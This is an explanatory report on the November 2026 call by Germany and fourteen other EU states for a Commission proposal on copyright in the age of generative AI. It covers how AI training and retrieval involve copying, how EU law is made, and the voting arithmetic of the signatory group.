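# The call by Germany and fourteen other EU states for new copyright law on AI (November 2026)

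## How AI training meets copyright, and how EU law is changed

On 17 November 2026, Germany and ten other EU member states urged the European Commission to propose new legislation protecting copyright in the age of AI (Euronews, *‘Time for action’*, 2026). By 20 November, when culture ministers met in Brussels, the group had grown to fifteen and wanted the proposal as soon as possible (*15 EU-Staaten wollen Urheberrecht an KI-Zeitalter anpassen*, 2026). The call created no duties for AI companies. Before any can apply, the Commission must present a bill, and the bill must pass through the EU's legislative procedure (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026).

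The dispute concerns generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music or video after training on large collections of existing works. Whether the companies behind these systems need permission to use a work depends on what they do with it at each step and which legal rights that involves.

### The rights in question

Copyright gives an author exclusive rights to allow or forbid particular uses of a work. The reproduction right covers copies, including temporary and partial ones, so a copy in a computer's working memory can count. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about a Danish firm that scanned newspapers for its clients, the EU Court of Justice held that copying even eleven words may be enough if they express the author's own intellectual creation. The right of communication to the public covers transmitting a work to people elsewhere, including putting it online for anyone to open when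 they like. Copyright does not cover facts or ideas, so anyone may retell the news that a minister has resigned, because the law protects only the journalist's way of telling it.

News publishers also have their own right under Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. For two years after publication, they can control how internet services copy their press publications and make them available online. The right does not cover hyperlinks or very short extracts. Lawyers call it a related or neighbouring right because it belongs to the firm that invested in the publication, not to the person who wrote the article.

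A single use of a work can involve two rights, and rights holders' income can depend on whether each needs its own licence. APA-OTS's *EuGH-Urteil schwächt Rechte der Kunstschaffenden in Europa* (2026), a press release written from the rights holders' side, gives a recent example from music. Online platforms used to acquire the reproduction right to store the songs in users' videos and, separately, the right to transmit them. According to the press release, the EU Court of Justice has now held that the reproduction right has no independent standing when platforms stream such uploads, and authors will earn less as a result. The ruling did not concern AI, but a chatbot that stores an article and then shows parts of it raises a similar question.

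### One article's path through an AI system

Suppose a freelance journalist writes an article and a newspaper puts it on its website. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, requests the article and saves it, which counts as a reproduction. The journalist could object, and so could the newspaper, under both the rights it acquired from the journalist by contract and its own press publishers' right. But the EU's text-and-data-mining exception of 2019 permits some copying for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. Much of the legal argument is about how much that exception covers.

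The developer then strips out menus and adverts, removes duplicates and stores the text in a dataset with millions of others, making more copies. Sometimes one organisation builds the dataset and another trains the model. If the builder posts the dataset online, the posting may be a communication to the public, and every developer who downloads it makes another copy. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), finds copying at all these stages, from scraping through training to the use of the finished model. It considers that each copy of a protected work needs the rights holder's authorisation unless an exception covers it, but its view does not bind EU courts.

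For training, software cuts the article into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. The model is a very large set of numerical parameters. It takes in a stretch of the text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the article and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. The computer has to hold the article in memory while this happens, so training involves at least a temporary reproduction. The trained model is a file of parameters in which nobody can simply look the article up.

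One article usually has only a faint influence on those parameters, but if a famous song lyric appears hundreds of times in the dataset, the model may reproduce it word for word when given the right prompt. This is called memorisation, and it raises the difficult legal question of whether the parameter file contains a copy of the lyric. If it does, the lyricist has a claim over the model itself, regardless of what users ask it, and every transfer of the file to another server makes another reproduction. If it does not, the claim must be based on the earlier copying or on the model's output.

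A Danish expert group has recommended that EU law make clear that providing an AI system amounts to communicating its training content to the public (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The group was also concerned with jurisdiction, because copyright is territorial and developers often train their models outside the EU. A rule that applies to offering the service would give courts in the member states a stronger basis for jurisdiction over AI cases. The group's request for clarification suggests that the point is unsettled under the present rules.

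A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the model alone cannot supply later news. Many chatbots therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a stored index, fetches documents and places passages from them in the model's input. This step also copies articles, whether or not they were in the training data. Newspapers have a particular stake in it because new articles are still within the two-year term of the press publishers' right, and a reader who gets the answer from the chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site.

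Finally, the user sees an answer. If it repeats sentences from the article or a verse of the lyric, the reproduction right may apply. The right of communication to the public may also apply, because the provider offers the service to everyone. An answer that gives the facts in new words may involve neither right. It is also open to argument whether the copy is made by the company whose system generated the text or by the user who typed the prompt.

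In practice, rights holders struggle to prove that their work was in the training data, as a claim requires. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that they mostly succeed only when the work is recognisable in the output. The stages with the most copying are hidden from outsiders, and the visible output often involves no copying in the legal sense. Demands for more openness about training data than the EU's AI Act already requires come largely from this gap.

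### What a collecting society does

Lyricists and the radio stations, bars and streaming services that use their songs are too numerous to find and negotiate with one another individually, so both sides deal with a collecting society. Authors and publishers entrust their rights to the society, which sells licences for its whole repertoire at standard rates, collects the fees, deducts its costs and divides the rest, as far as it can, according to how much each work was used. In Germany, GEMA does this for music and VG Wort for texts. Contracts with similar societies abroad let them license foreign works too.

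Societies also collect money for uses that authors can't refuse. For example, German law lets people copy works for private use, and in return the makers and importers of copying devices and storage media pay a levy, which the societies distribute. An exclusive right lets an author refuse permission and therefore bargain over the price, while a remuneration claim like the levy only provides payment. The difference matters for AI because a law could give creators either one.

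The societies' usual method is hard to apply to AI training because developers rarely disclose their training data work by work. A radio station can hand over its playlist, so the society knows whom to pay, but a society that collected a fee from an AI developer would need another way to divide it. The societies still want a part in this market. In May, GESAC (2026), which represents authors' societies in Europe, complained of AI models trained on copyrighted content "without authorisation, transparency and remuneration". If the law required licences, its members would handle many of them.

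### How the EU makes a law

Under the EU treaties, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose a law of this kind. The handbook that the Council of the EU (2018) issues to governments preparing to chair its meetings mentions a few exceptions, including foreign policy and certain drafts from the Court of Justice or the European Central Bank, but not copyright. The fifteen governments therefore cannot introduce a copyright bill themselves, and neither can the European Parliament. The Council, where each national government has one minister, can formally request a proposal by simple majority (fourteen of the 27 states), and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. Parliament has a similar power, but neither institution can compel the Commission to act.

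A proposal goes to Parliament and the Council, and both can amend it. In the Council, national officials in a working party first go through the text article by article, without voting. Copyright has its own working party. Although there was no bill to negotiate, in December 2024 it received the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024), which summarises the member states' views. Questions the officials cannot resolve go to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, and the hardest go to the ministers. National parliaments get eight weeks to comment before the Council may schedule a decision. The Council and Parliament each settle a position, usually negotiate a compromise with the Commission present, and must then approve the same text.

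A new copyright directive would take close to five years to reach national law if it followed the timetable of the 2019 one. The Commission proposed that directive in September 2016. Member states agreed their negotiating mandate in May 2018, despite protests from the technology industry. CCIA's *EU Countries’ Adopted Position on Copyright Will Hurt Internet Users* (2018) criticised the press publishers' right in particular. The EU adopted the directive in April 2019, and governments had until June 2021 to write it into national law. They had to do so because a directive sets a result and leaves each country to pass its own legislation, whereas a regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly.

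The Council decides most legislation, including copyright law, by qualified majority. At least 55% of member states must vote in favour, which means fifteen of the 27, and those states must together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The population figures come from a table in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009), and the Council updates the table every year. In the version that applied from January 2024, the EU had about 450.5 million people, so a qualified majority needed states with some 292.8 million.

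Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other. On the 2024 figures, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland together had 66.1% of the population, enough for the second threshold but ten states short of the first. The fifteen smallest members would meet the first threshold with only 13.6% of the population. Under the treaty, it takes at least four states to block a law on population alone, so Germany, France and Italy could not do it by themselves, even with 47% of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the thresholds. In May 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026), ministers adopted a regulation on support for displaced workers with Sweden voting against and Austria and Poland abstaining. The other 24 states had about 87% of the population on the 2024 figures, well above what both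 thresholds required.

The ministers for education, youth, culture and sport adopted that employment law. This makes no legal difference because, as the Council of the EU explains, the Council is a single entity and any of its ten configurations can adopt an act from another policy area. Which ministers support a proposal does matter somewhat politically. A culture minister can sign a call for stronger copyright, but a vote on a bill represents the position of the whole government, and an economy or digital ministry may see AI differently.

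### Any-other-business notes

Governments that want the Commission to propose a law can press for one quietly by letter. The *Joint letter regarding the need for a legislative proposal* (2024), for instance, went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for copyright, and concerned the international reach of EU copyright rules. Governments can also press more visibly by raising a topic under "any other business", the last part of a Council agenda. Any government may do this if it supplies an any-other-business note, a short explanatory paper that one or more governments put before the meeting for information. The note has no legal force, and under the Council's handbook an any-other-business item can lead to neither a discussion nor a decision.

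A note has few consequences, so it is easy to submit. The sponsors have to agree only among themselves, while formal Council conclusions need the Council's approval. The Commission normally attends, so ministers can address it directly in front of their colleagues. Other governments can also add their support at the meeting, as thirteen did when Slovakia presented a note on child safety online in May 2026.

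Spain, Germany and six other states raised copyright at the same two-day meeting. In a three-page note, *On the necessity of assessing the EU copyright legal framework* (Council of the EU, 2026), they asked for "a thorough assessment" of the existing law in the light of AI and an exchange of views on possible proposals. *AI and Copyright* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that, despite the handbook's ban on discussion, culture ministers spent nearly an hour calling on the Commission to reopen the copyright debate. But the note was one of seventeen any-other-business items on the agenda, and the minutes of the Council of the EU record only that the Council "took note of the information".

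## What the ministers asked for in November 2026

In May 2026, eight governments asked the Commission to assess EU copyright law in the light of AI. By November, a larger group wanted a legislative proposal as soon as possible, according to the German government's statements and press reports. The group also wanted appropriate payment for authors and rights holders, transparency about training data, better means of enforcing copyright, and continued lawful access to content for AI companies.

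The fifteen governments may not all equally support each of these demands. Hesse presents the proposal and the payment as demands of the whole group, but attributes the calls for transparency and enforcement to Wolfram Weimer, the German government's commissioner for culture and media, who led the initiative. The point about continued access comes in the same passage. The governments' joint text may well be more exact than one minister's account.

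### From 17 to 20 November

The culture ministers met on Friday 20 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Education, Youth, Culture and Sport Council (Culture and Sport)* (2026). Euronews had reported on Tuesday 17 November that they would meet on Thursday, but that was when the education and youth ministers met, according to the Council's *Education, Youth, Culture and Sport Council (Education and Youth)* (2026). Both sessions belong to the same Council configuration, which probably explains the error. Four more governments joined the call between Tuesday's report and Friday's meeting.

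Schlinger (2026) reports in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* that the fifteen ministers put copyright and generative AI on Friday's agenda themselves, and that the message from Brussels was that it was "time to act". There was no bill to negotiate, so the item most likely came under any other business, as the eight-state note had in May. Hesse writes that Weimer pushed for the initiative at the meeting. Neither journalist quotes another minister or a reply from the Commission, and Weimer's quoted remarks come from press statements, so they may differ from what he told his colleagues.

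Besides copyright, ministers dealt that day with age limits for social media, a revision of the EU's audiovisual media rules, and a culture work plan for 2027 to 2030 that is to take more account of AI. Weimer again argued for European ownership of TikTok. Germany warned that new EU digital rules could disproportionately harm the funding of journalism. The title of the German press release, which Hesse links to, named strong copyright and the protection of minors in the media as Weimer's highest priorities.

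### A proposal "as soon as possible"

According to Schlinger, Weimer's office said that the fifteen states wanted the Commission to present "as soon as possible" a legislative proposal to strengthen copyright in the AI age. The original eleven states had already asked for a proposal as soon as possible, according to 24 Orë's *Gjermania dhe 10 vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të reja* (2026), an Albanian news report of 17 November.

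This is the most definite of the five demands, because it specifies who should act and what they should produce. A report, guidelines or a voluntary code for AI companies would not meet it, and neither would a strategy, because a strategy does not change anyone's rights. The Kulturstaatsminister's *Eckpunktepapier FORTSCHRITTSAGENDA KULTUR + KI (Arbeitstitel)*, a draft agenda on culture and AI by Germany's federal and state governments, says the Commission has announced an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors for early 2027.

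The ministers gave no deadline, and the Commission was already working on copyright. In May it had announced a "targeted initiative for a better copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, lists this as a planned directive in its entry *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon* (2026). A consultation followed in the autumn. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reports that it covered the use of protected content in AI, live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. Replies were due by 3 November, two weeks before the ministers' call became public.

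Weimer's office spoke of a "better copyright environment for creativity and innovation in Europe", which is nearly the title of the Commission's initiative. The fifteen states therefore seem to have wanted the Commission to turn existing work into a bill quickly. The Commission usually prepares an impact assessment before it proposes a major law, so "as soon as possible" could mean after a full assessment or with a more limited one.

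The ministers may also have wanted a stronger bill than the Commission had in mind. Weimer's office hoped for a framework that could ensure payment, while the Commission planned to consider better enforcement and to make licensing between rights holders and AI providers easier. Even with easier licensing, a company could decline to buy a licence, for instance because it believes the text-and-data-mining exception already allows the copying.

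The reported demands do not specify what form the new law should take. The Commission could amend the 2019 copyright directive or propose a separate act, and it could choose a regulation rather than a directive. Amending the 2019 directive would let Parliament and the Council revisit other disputed parts of it, such as the press publishers' right. A separate act would carry less of that risk, but it would have to work alongside an exception that remained in force.

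### Appropriate payment

The fifteen states want authors and rights holders to receive appropriate payment when companies use their content for AI. Few on the rights holders' side would object, partly because the demand leaves most practical questions unanswered.

"Appropriate payment" leaves open both the amount and the type of claim. German copyright law uses the same expression, *angemessene Vergütung*, both for what an author can demand from a publisher under a contract and for the levy on copying devices. Either a law requiring AI companies to negotiate licences or one setting a flat fee could therefore provide "appropriate payment".

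It is also unclear which use would trigger the payment. "Use for AI" could mean copying works to train a model, fetching them to answer a question, or generating output that competes with them. The choice affects which companies would pay. If a German firm builds a chatbot on a model that an American developer trained, the developer would pay a fee on training, while the firm would probably pay a fee on output, at least initially. A fee on new training would also bring in nothing for works that companies have already used, unless the law applied retroactively. Cornelißen reports that the German government came out in favour of a fee on output a week after the meeting, but the reported wording of the call does not commit the other fourteen states to that.

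The call names both authors and rights holders, but the ministers' reported demands contain no rule for dividing the money between them, or among the millions of people whose works are in a large dataset. The two groups' interests can differ. A newspaper, for example, might hold the rights to a freelance journalist's article and collect the whole fee. The 2019 directive deals with a similar problem for the press publishers' right by entitling journalists to an "appropriate share" of the publisher's revenue, again without setting a percentage.

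### Transparency about training data

Weimer asked for more transparency about training data. The AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the remarks that Hesse and Schlinger report, he did not say how much further a new law should go.

The right level of detail depends on how people will use the information. A publisher deciding whether to approach a developer about a licence may only need to know that the developer's crawler visited its website. A collecting society dividing up a fee needs to know roughly how much of each repertoire was used in training. An author who sues needs evidence about a particular work. A list of the largest datasets would hardly help the author, though it would be of some use to the publisher.

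It also matters who would see the information. AI companies often treat the make-up of their training data as a trade secret, and a public list would reveal it to competitors. A law could instead give the full records to an authority, or let a court order a company to disclose them during a case. This would protect the secret better, but an author would first need some reason to start a case.

Taken literally, the demand also excludes articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, because these are not training data. This use matters a great deal to newspapers. Even a complete list of a model's training data would not show a publisher how often the chatbot had drawn on that morning's articles. It is unclear whether the ministers meant to include such retrieval.

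### Better enforcement

Weimer also wanted better ways to enforce existing copyright, which suggests he thinks authors already have rights against AI companies but cannot use them in practice. The problems of proof and jurisdiction support this view in some cases.

Several measures would fit the description. Legislators could let courts presume that a developer used a work if the developer failed to keep or disclose proper records. They could settle which country's law applies to a model trained abroad and offered in Europe. Or they could give a public authority the power to investigate, so that an illustrator would not have to take on a large company alone. A presumption of use would most help people who cannot find out what a model was trained on. AI companies would probably resist it most, because they would have to prove that they had not used a work.

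However, enforcement can only help where someone has a right to enforce. Suppose a developer copied two photographers' pictures from the web, and only one photographer had opted out in a valid machine-readable form. If the mining exception covers AI training, the developer infringed only her copyright. Better access to evidence or a faster court would help her but not the other photographer, who would need a narrower exception or a new right to payment. The value of this demand therefore depends heavily on what the exception covers.

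### Continued access and the mining exception

In Hesse's account, AI companies should still be able to access protected content lawfully. This rules out a general ban on training with protected works, which nobody in the group seems to have proposed. It leaves unclear whether companies would have to pay, because access can be lawful under a paid licence or under an exception that allows copying without payment.

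The reported demands include no request to repeal, narrow or clarify the mining exception. Neither Hesse's account nor the statement Schlinger quotes mentions the exception. This is the largest gap in what the German side told the public, because the exception is the main rule AI companies rely on when they copy works in the EU without permission.

The three options would have quite different effects:

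- If legislators narrowed the exception so that it no longer covered generative AI, developers would need permission for the copying involved in training, and rights holders could set a price or refuse.
- If they clarified it, the result would depend on the direction. They could confirm that training falls outside the exception, or that it falls inside, which would end one of the rights holders' best legal arguments.
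- If they left it alone and added a duty to pay, developers could go on copying works whose owners had not opted out, but not for free.

The word "continued" points slightly towards keeping the exception in some form, because much of the lawful access that companies have today depends on it, while "strengthening copyright" points the other way. Both phrases are compatible with adding a payment duty to the existing exception, or with narrowing the exception and making licensing easy, so I would not infer from either phrase that the ministers have chosen between these options.

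In May at least one minister had been more specific. Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, raised three legal issues, according to Agence Europe's *Eight EU countries in favour of fair remuneration for AI*. One was the need to clarify the scope of the provision that allows people to reproduce protected works under certain conditions, presumably the mining exception. Spain was also among the fifteen in November. Fifteen governments can agree more easily on a call for payment and stronger copyright than on the exception, because some may want to keep the rule that lets their own AI companies train without a licence. That might explain why the fifteen took no position on the exception, although there is no direct evidence for this.

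### Weimer's argument

"Creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry," Weimer said in the statement Schlinger quotes. He called it the product of work, talent and passion, and argued that anyone who uses it must respect it and therefore pay appropriately for it. He wanted above all transparency, strong copyright and fair competition, so that creators get paid.

Germany had already made similar arguments at home. The federal and state governments' draft agenda treats fair pay, effective protection of rights and a share for creators in the value AI produces as central questions for culture. The governments intended it as a basis for common positions in the EU. It also quotes Germany's coalition agreement, according to which AI has great artistic and economic potential provided that copyright is respected. But the agenda covers only culture, including film, and leaves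 out the media and the wider creative industries. The reports on the November call mention no such limit, and news publishers would certainly count as rights holders.

Weimer's moral argument is easy to follow. AI companies sell a product they could not have built without other people's work, and many of those people received nothing. The legal argument needs another step, because EU copyright does not reward effort as such. In *Football Dataco*, a 2012 case about football fixture lists, the EU Court of Justice held that significant labour and skill could not by themselves justify copyright protection. An AI company can argue that its model takes from books only what any reader may take, such as facts, ideas and style. The usual reply is that the company, unlike a human reader, makes copies in order to learn, and does so on a scale that lets its product compete with the authors it learned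 from. Whether those copies need permission again depends on the exception.

The raw-material comparison also supports payment better than it supports control. Weimer complained that the material is free, and a compulsory fee would answer that. Under such a fee, a novelist who does not want her books in any model at any price would be paid but could not keep them out. The comparison could also support a stronger right to refuse, since ore has a price because a mine owner can refuse to sell it, while an author who has not opted out may find that her work has already been copied.

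His call for fair competition is also ambiguous. It could refer to human creators who compete with cheap AI output, to AI companies that pay for licences while rivals do not, or to European developers who follow EU rules while others train elsewhere. A fee applied equally to everyone who offers AI in the EU might help all three groups. A fee only on training done inside the EU would leave European developers worse off than foreign competitors.

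### Legal effect

The call creates no duty for AI companies and does not change which works they may lawfully copy. It also gives them no new defence against infringement claims. Rights holders have the same claims as before, and the existing opt-out and the AI Act's copyright duties still apply.

The joint appeal does not bind the Commission. Fourteen states, one fewer than joined the appeal, are enough for the Council to formally request a proposal, but the Council must adopt that request as an institution. A joint appeal by fifteen ministers is not such a request, even if they make it at a Council meeting, and there is no report of a vote. On 3 December, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026), thirteen countries appealed again, at Germany's initiative, for a revision that would oblige AI companies to pay.

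The governments did not commit themselves to supporting any resulting bill, and the call should carry little weight in court. In *Antonissen*, a 1991 case on the free movement of workers, the EU Court of Justice refused to interpret a law in light of a declaration in the Council's minutes, because the law's wording did not refer to it. That declaration was made when the Council adopted the law, whereas the ministers in Brussels spoke more than seven years after the EU adopted the copyright directive.

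## Which countries signed, and how the group formed

Germany, Austria, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland were among the fifteen states behind the November call. Schlinger names the first five, and Hesse adds Poland. Neither journalist gives a full list, so the other nine are less certain. Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovenia and Slovakia are the most likely, because they signed a related note with Germany, Austria and Spain in May.

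Governments submitted several papers on AI and copyright to the Council or the Commission between May 2025 and December 2026, and the signatories kept changing. Spain is the only state known to have signed the two earlier notes and the November call. Germany, which led the call, did not sign the first note. The population shares below are approximate and based on the Council's 2024 figures.

| Date | Paper | Signatories | Share of EU population |
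|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Note on copyright and on transparency under the AI Act | Hungary, Italy, Portugal, Spain; France supported it orally | 28% without France |
| May 2026 | Note asking for an assessment of EU copyright law | Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain | 38% |
| 17 November 2026 | Call for a legislative proposal | Germany and ten others | Unclear |
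| 20 November 2026 | The same call, with four more states | Austria, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and nine others | At least 63% |
| 3 December 2026 | Appeal for a statutory right to payment | Germany and twelve others | Unclear |

### The first note, May 2025

Hungary, Italy, Portugal and Spain raised the subject under "any other business" at the culture ministers' meeting in May 2025. The title of their note, as given in the Council of the EU's minutes, includes the words "safeguarding copyright and related rights and ensuring transparency under the AI Act".

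The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission had not yet decided how much detail developers must give in their summaries of training data. The four governments could therefore still hope to influence how the Commission applied the Act, which required no new legislation. They were probably asking for much less than the ministers did in November 2026.

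France did not sign, but a corrected version of the minutes records the note as "orally supported by France". Germany did not sign either, possibly because its new government, with Weimer as culture commissioner, had taken office only about a week before the meeting.

### What governments told the Danish presidency

A few days before Denmark took over the Council's rotating six-month presidency in July 2025, it sent the other governments a questionnaire on copyright licensing. Twenty answered the questions about AI. The Danish presidency summarised their replies, without naming the governments, in a November 2025 draft, the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). Article 15 of the CDSM directive, the 2019 copyright directive, contains the press publishers' right.

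The Danes asked about that right because it offered some experience of getting internet companies to pay for content. The results were mixed. Several states had authorised collecting societies to license the publications of non-members as well as members, so a company need not find every publisher, but the societies had concluded few such agreements. In one state, the society gave up its authorisation after the culture ministry rejected its proposed fees and several publishers withdrew.

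One internet company had signed individual agreements covering more than 5,000 press publications in 24 member states, according to one government. Several governments said such agreements used the companies' standard terms. Licensing can evidently spread quickly when a large company wants it to, but the company may then largely decide the terms. Publishers in several states complained that some companies would not share the data needed to work out a fair price.

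Governments knew much less about AI licences. Half of the twenty were unaware of any in their country, while the others knew of deals or early negotiations, mainly in music and the press. Sixteen could not say whether the licences covered only training or also the use of works in a finished system. This makes it hard to judge from their answers whether a licensing market was developing without new legislation.

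Governments disagreed most clearly over whether the AI Act's duties were enough. A "strong majority" wanted further measures, while a few urged caution. Three of the cautious governments acknowledged difficulties with transparency but wanted to see what the AI Act achieved first, as its duties for model developers had applied for only a few months. They also worried that fast technical change could soon make new legislation outdated. One government wanted to wait for pending rulings from the EU Court of Justice and national courts.

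Those who wanted action disagreed on the remedy. Some found that the opt-out did not work for generative AI. One proposal would let collecting societies opt out for all their members at once, which would make it easier to reserve rights but leave the mining exception in place. Another would replace the opt-out with an opt-in, which would largely remove the exception for generative AI because developers would need permission from the start.

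In December, the presidency turned the answers into a list of seven possible changes to EU law, in a Council of the EU stocktaking paper on the same *Policy questionnaire* (2025):

- legislation on which copyright-related acts take place in training, distribution and output
- licensing terms recognised across the EU
- enforcement tools and an infrastructure for collective licensing
- a duty on AI providers to reject prompts and avoid outputs that may infringe copyright
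- more transparency than the AI Act requires
- collective licences for particular sectors, or standard contracts for individual ones
- a rebuttable presumption that an AI developer or provider used protected content

The first item would deal with a legal uncertainty that several governments had reported. The Danish expert group's recommendation on communication to the public is one way to resolve part of it. Several of the other changes would have less effect if the law stayed unclear. For example, a developer who believes that training needs no licence would have little reason to use a standard licence for it.

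The stocktaking paper is good evidence that many governments wanted more than the AI Act, but the Danish presidency, which wrote it, had its own view. The Danes wrote that there seemed to be "a growing inequality between copyright holders and the tech industry", and their final text described the majority as calling for "immediate further action", which is stronger than the draft's wording. MLex's *Make adjustments to AI copyright laws, EU governments say* (2025) reported more cautiously that "a significant number" of the 21 governments that had replied to some of the questions saw a need for further initiatives.

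But the Danes also reported answers they probably did not want. Denmark was planning a national law against digital imitations of people's faces and voices, yet it wrote in its paper that most governments were wary of a specific EU right over performers' likeness. That makes it less likely that the presidency invented a majority on licensing.

### Eight states in May 2026

Spain took the lead again in May 2026. GESAC thanked it for bringing the issue to the Council "together with" the seven other signatories. Of the eight countries, only Spain and Portugal had also signed the 2025 note. Germany, Austria, Estonia, Greece, Slovenia and Slovakia were new, while Hungary and Italy, which had signed in 2025, did not sign this time.

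Hungary and Italy did not sign the note, but they may have had reasons other than a change of mind, such as lack of time. Poland and Denmark did not sign either, although the note refers to "preliminary discussions" on the subject under their presidencies.

Most of the eight governments' Council of the EU document quotes the European Parliament's resolution of March 2026, including its finding that existing law does not solve the problem of licensing works for generative AI. The governments' own request comes only in the last paragraph and is much milder. They asked for an assessment of the law, but not for payment or a bill.

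This may have helped them find eight signatories. The note attributed Parliament's statements to Parliament, so a government could sign without endorsing all of them. Agence Europe summed up the eight states' position as support for "fair remuneration", which goes further than the request in their note.

By November, the Commission had announced its own copyright initiative and finished consulting on it. Asking for an assessment would have achieved little, so governments that wanted to influence the result had reason to ask for a bill.

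### From eleven signatories to fifteen

The group had eleven members on Tuesday 17 November. Two days later, Burnod (2026) reported in *IA et droit d'auteur* that twelve states were expected to make the request on Friday. In the end fifteen did, so about three probably joined within a day or so of the meeting.

France was very likely one of the four late signatories. Burnod reported on Thursday that French rights holders were pressing President Emmanuel Macron and the ministers Sébastien Lecornu and Catherine Pégard to support the initiative. The rights holders would have had little reason to press them if France had already signed.

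The Netherlands and Poland could have joined at either stage. If all eight signatories of the May note were among the original eleven, the other three could have included both countries. But one of the eight may have dropped out or signed late.

These late additions suggest that Germany did not have to renegotiate the call for each new signatory. Three or four governments could hardly have agreed on detailed changes and had eleven others accept them in so short a time. They more likely joined an existing text, which is easier when the text does not specify who would pay, for what use and how much.

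### France's change of position

France spoke in favour of the first note in 2025 but did not sign the second. Szczepanski wrote that France "stood out for its minimal involvement" in the May 2026 debate and that its culture minister was absent. France signed the call for legislation in November 2026.

French authors' and publishers' associations sued Meta in March 2025, accusing it of training AI on their works without permission. That year, France's culture and digital ministers held talks with rights holders and AI developers about licensing. One of the unnamed governments in the Danish draft was probably France, because it described talks of this kind and mentioned a proposal to legislate if no licensing market emerged.

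Senator Laure Darcos and several colleagues then proposed a bill to help rights holders with the problem of proof. Like the last item on the Danish list, it would create a presumption of use, which would apply if there were signs that an AI provider had probably used a protected work. The Senate passed the bill, and it was on the National Assembly's agenda on 19 November, the day before the culture ministers met in Brussels.

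The government therefore faced the question in Paris and Brussels within two days, with rights holders lobbying in both places. This is the most plausible reason for the change, though the timing alone cannot prove it. France also has AI companies to consider, especially Mistral, one of Europe's best-known model developers. The November call would not have forced the government to choose between these companies and the rights holders, because it asked for both payment and continued lawful access.

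France's decision to sign the European initiative does not show that its government supported the Darcos bill, because both supporters and opponents of the bill could use the initiative to argue their case. Supporters could present it as the next step, since a French presumption would apply only in cases under French law. Opponents could argue that France should wait for a common EU rule rather than burden its own companies first.

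### The appeal of 3 December

Germany and twelve other states asked the Commission to consider giving creators a statutory right to payment when someone uses their works to develop AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (2026) describes the aim as payments to artists, writers and musicians.

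It is unclear which states joined Germany, and whether they made the appeal in a letter or at a ministerial meeting.

The December appeal was more specific than the November call about what the law should contain. It named a statutory right, while November's demand for "appropriate payment" had left the type of claim open. But the thirteen seem to have asked for less commitment. They wanted the Commission only to consider such a right, while the ministers in November had wanted a bill as soon as possible.

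The reported wording also ties payment to the development of AI, which suggests a fee on training. A few days earlier, the German government had supported a fee on output. Germany may have accepted a broader formula to win allies, or the news agency may have used "development" loosely. It is hard to tell which without the exact text.

The December text was different from the earlier one, and in some countries another ministry may have had to approve it. Some of the thirteen countries behind it may not have been among the original fifteen. For these reasons, the lower number does not show that two countries left the group. It does fit the expected pattern of some governments supporting payment in general but hesitating over a particular right.

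### The states that stayed out

Twelve member states did not join the November call, and little is known about their reasons. Some may have opposed new legislation, while others may have preferred to wait for the Commission or failed to get another ministry's approval in time. The caution that some governments expressed to the Danes is the best guide to possible objections, but it is anonymous and a year old. A government that wanted, in late 2025, to see the AI Act at work first might no longer have felt the need to wait by November 2026.

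Seven governments had not answered the Danish questions about AI. One government that replied to the questionnaire suggested considering whether to replace the press publishers' right with other support for news, such as subsidies through the tax system. That government would probably be sceptical of a similar new right against AI companies. Another saw a need to reform copyright because of AI but wanted the EU to weigh fair pay against its competitiveness, so it could have either signed the November call or stayed out of it.

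### Would fifteen signatures be enough to pass a law?

The eleven original signatories were four states short of the number needed for a qualified majority. The group of fifteen had exactly that number, and very probably the required 65% of the EU's population too.

The six states that Schlinger and Hesse name had about 59% of the EU's population on the 2024 figures (Germany 19%, France 15%, Spain 11%, Poland 8%, the Netherlands 4% and Austria 2%). The nine others had to add about 6 percentage points, or some 28 million people, for the group to reach 65%. The nine smallest remaining members would add only about 4 points, leaving the group at 63%.

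That combination is unlikely. Italy or Romania alone would lift the group above 65%, whichever eight states made up the rest. So would any two of Belgium, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Portugal and Sweden. If the other five signatories of the May note signed again, the fifteen included both Greece and Portugal. The group would have had at least 66% even if its last four members were Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus and Latvia. The Council updates its population table every year, but the shares change too slowly to affect this conclusion much.

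The group's weaker point is its number of states. If no other state supported a bill, all fifteen would have to vote for it. Even an abstention by Malta, if it was in the group, would leave fourteen votes in favour and defeat the bill. Supporters would therefore want a few of the twelve other states as a margin.

A smaller group can still block a bill. The eight signatories of the May note had 38% of the EU's population, which was enough to block an attempt to weaken copyright but not to pass a law strengthening it.

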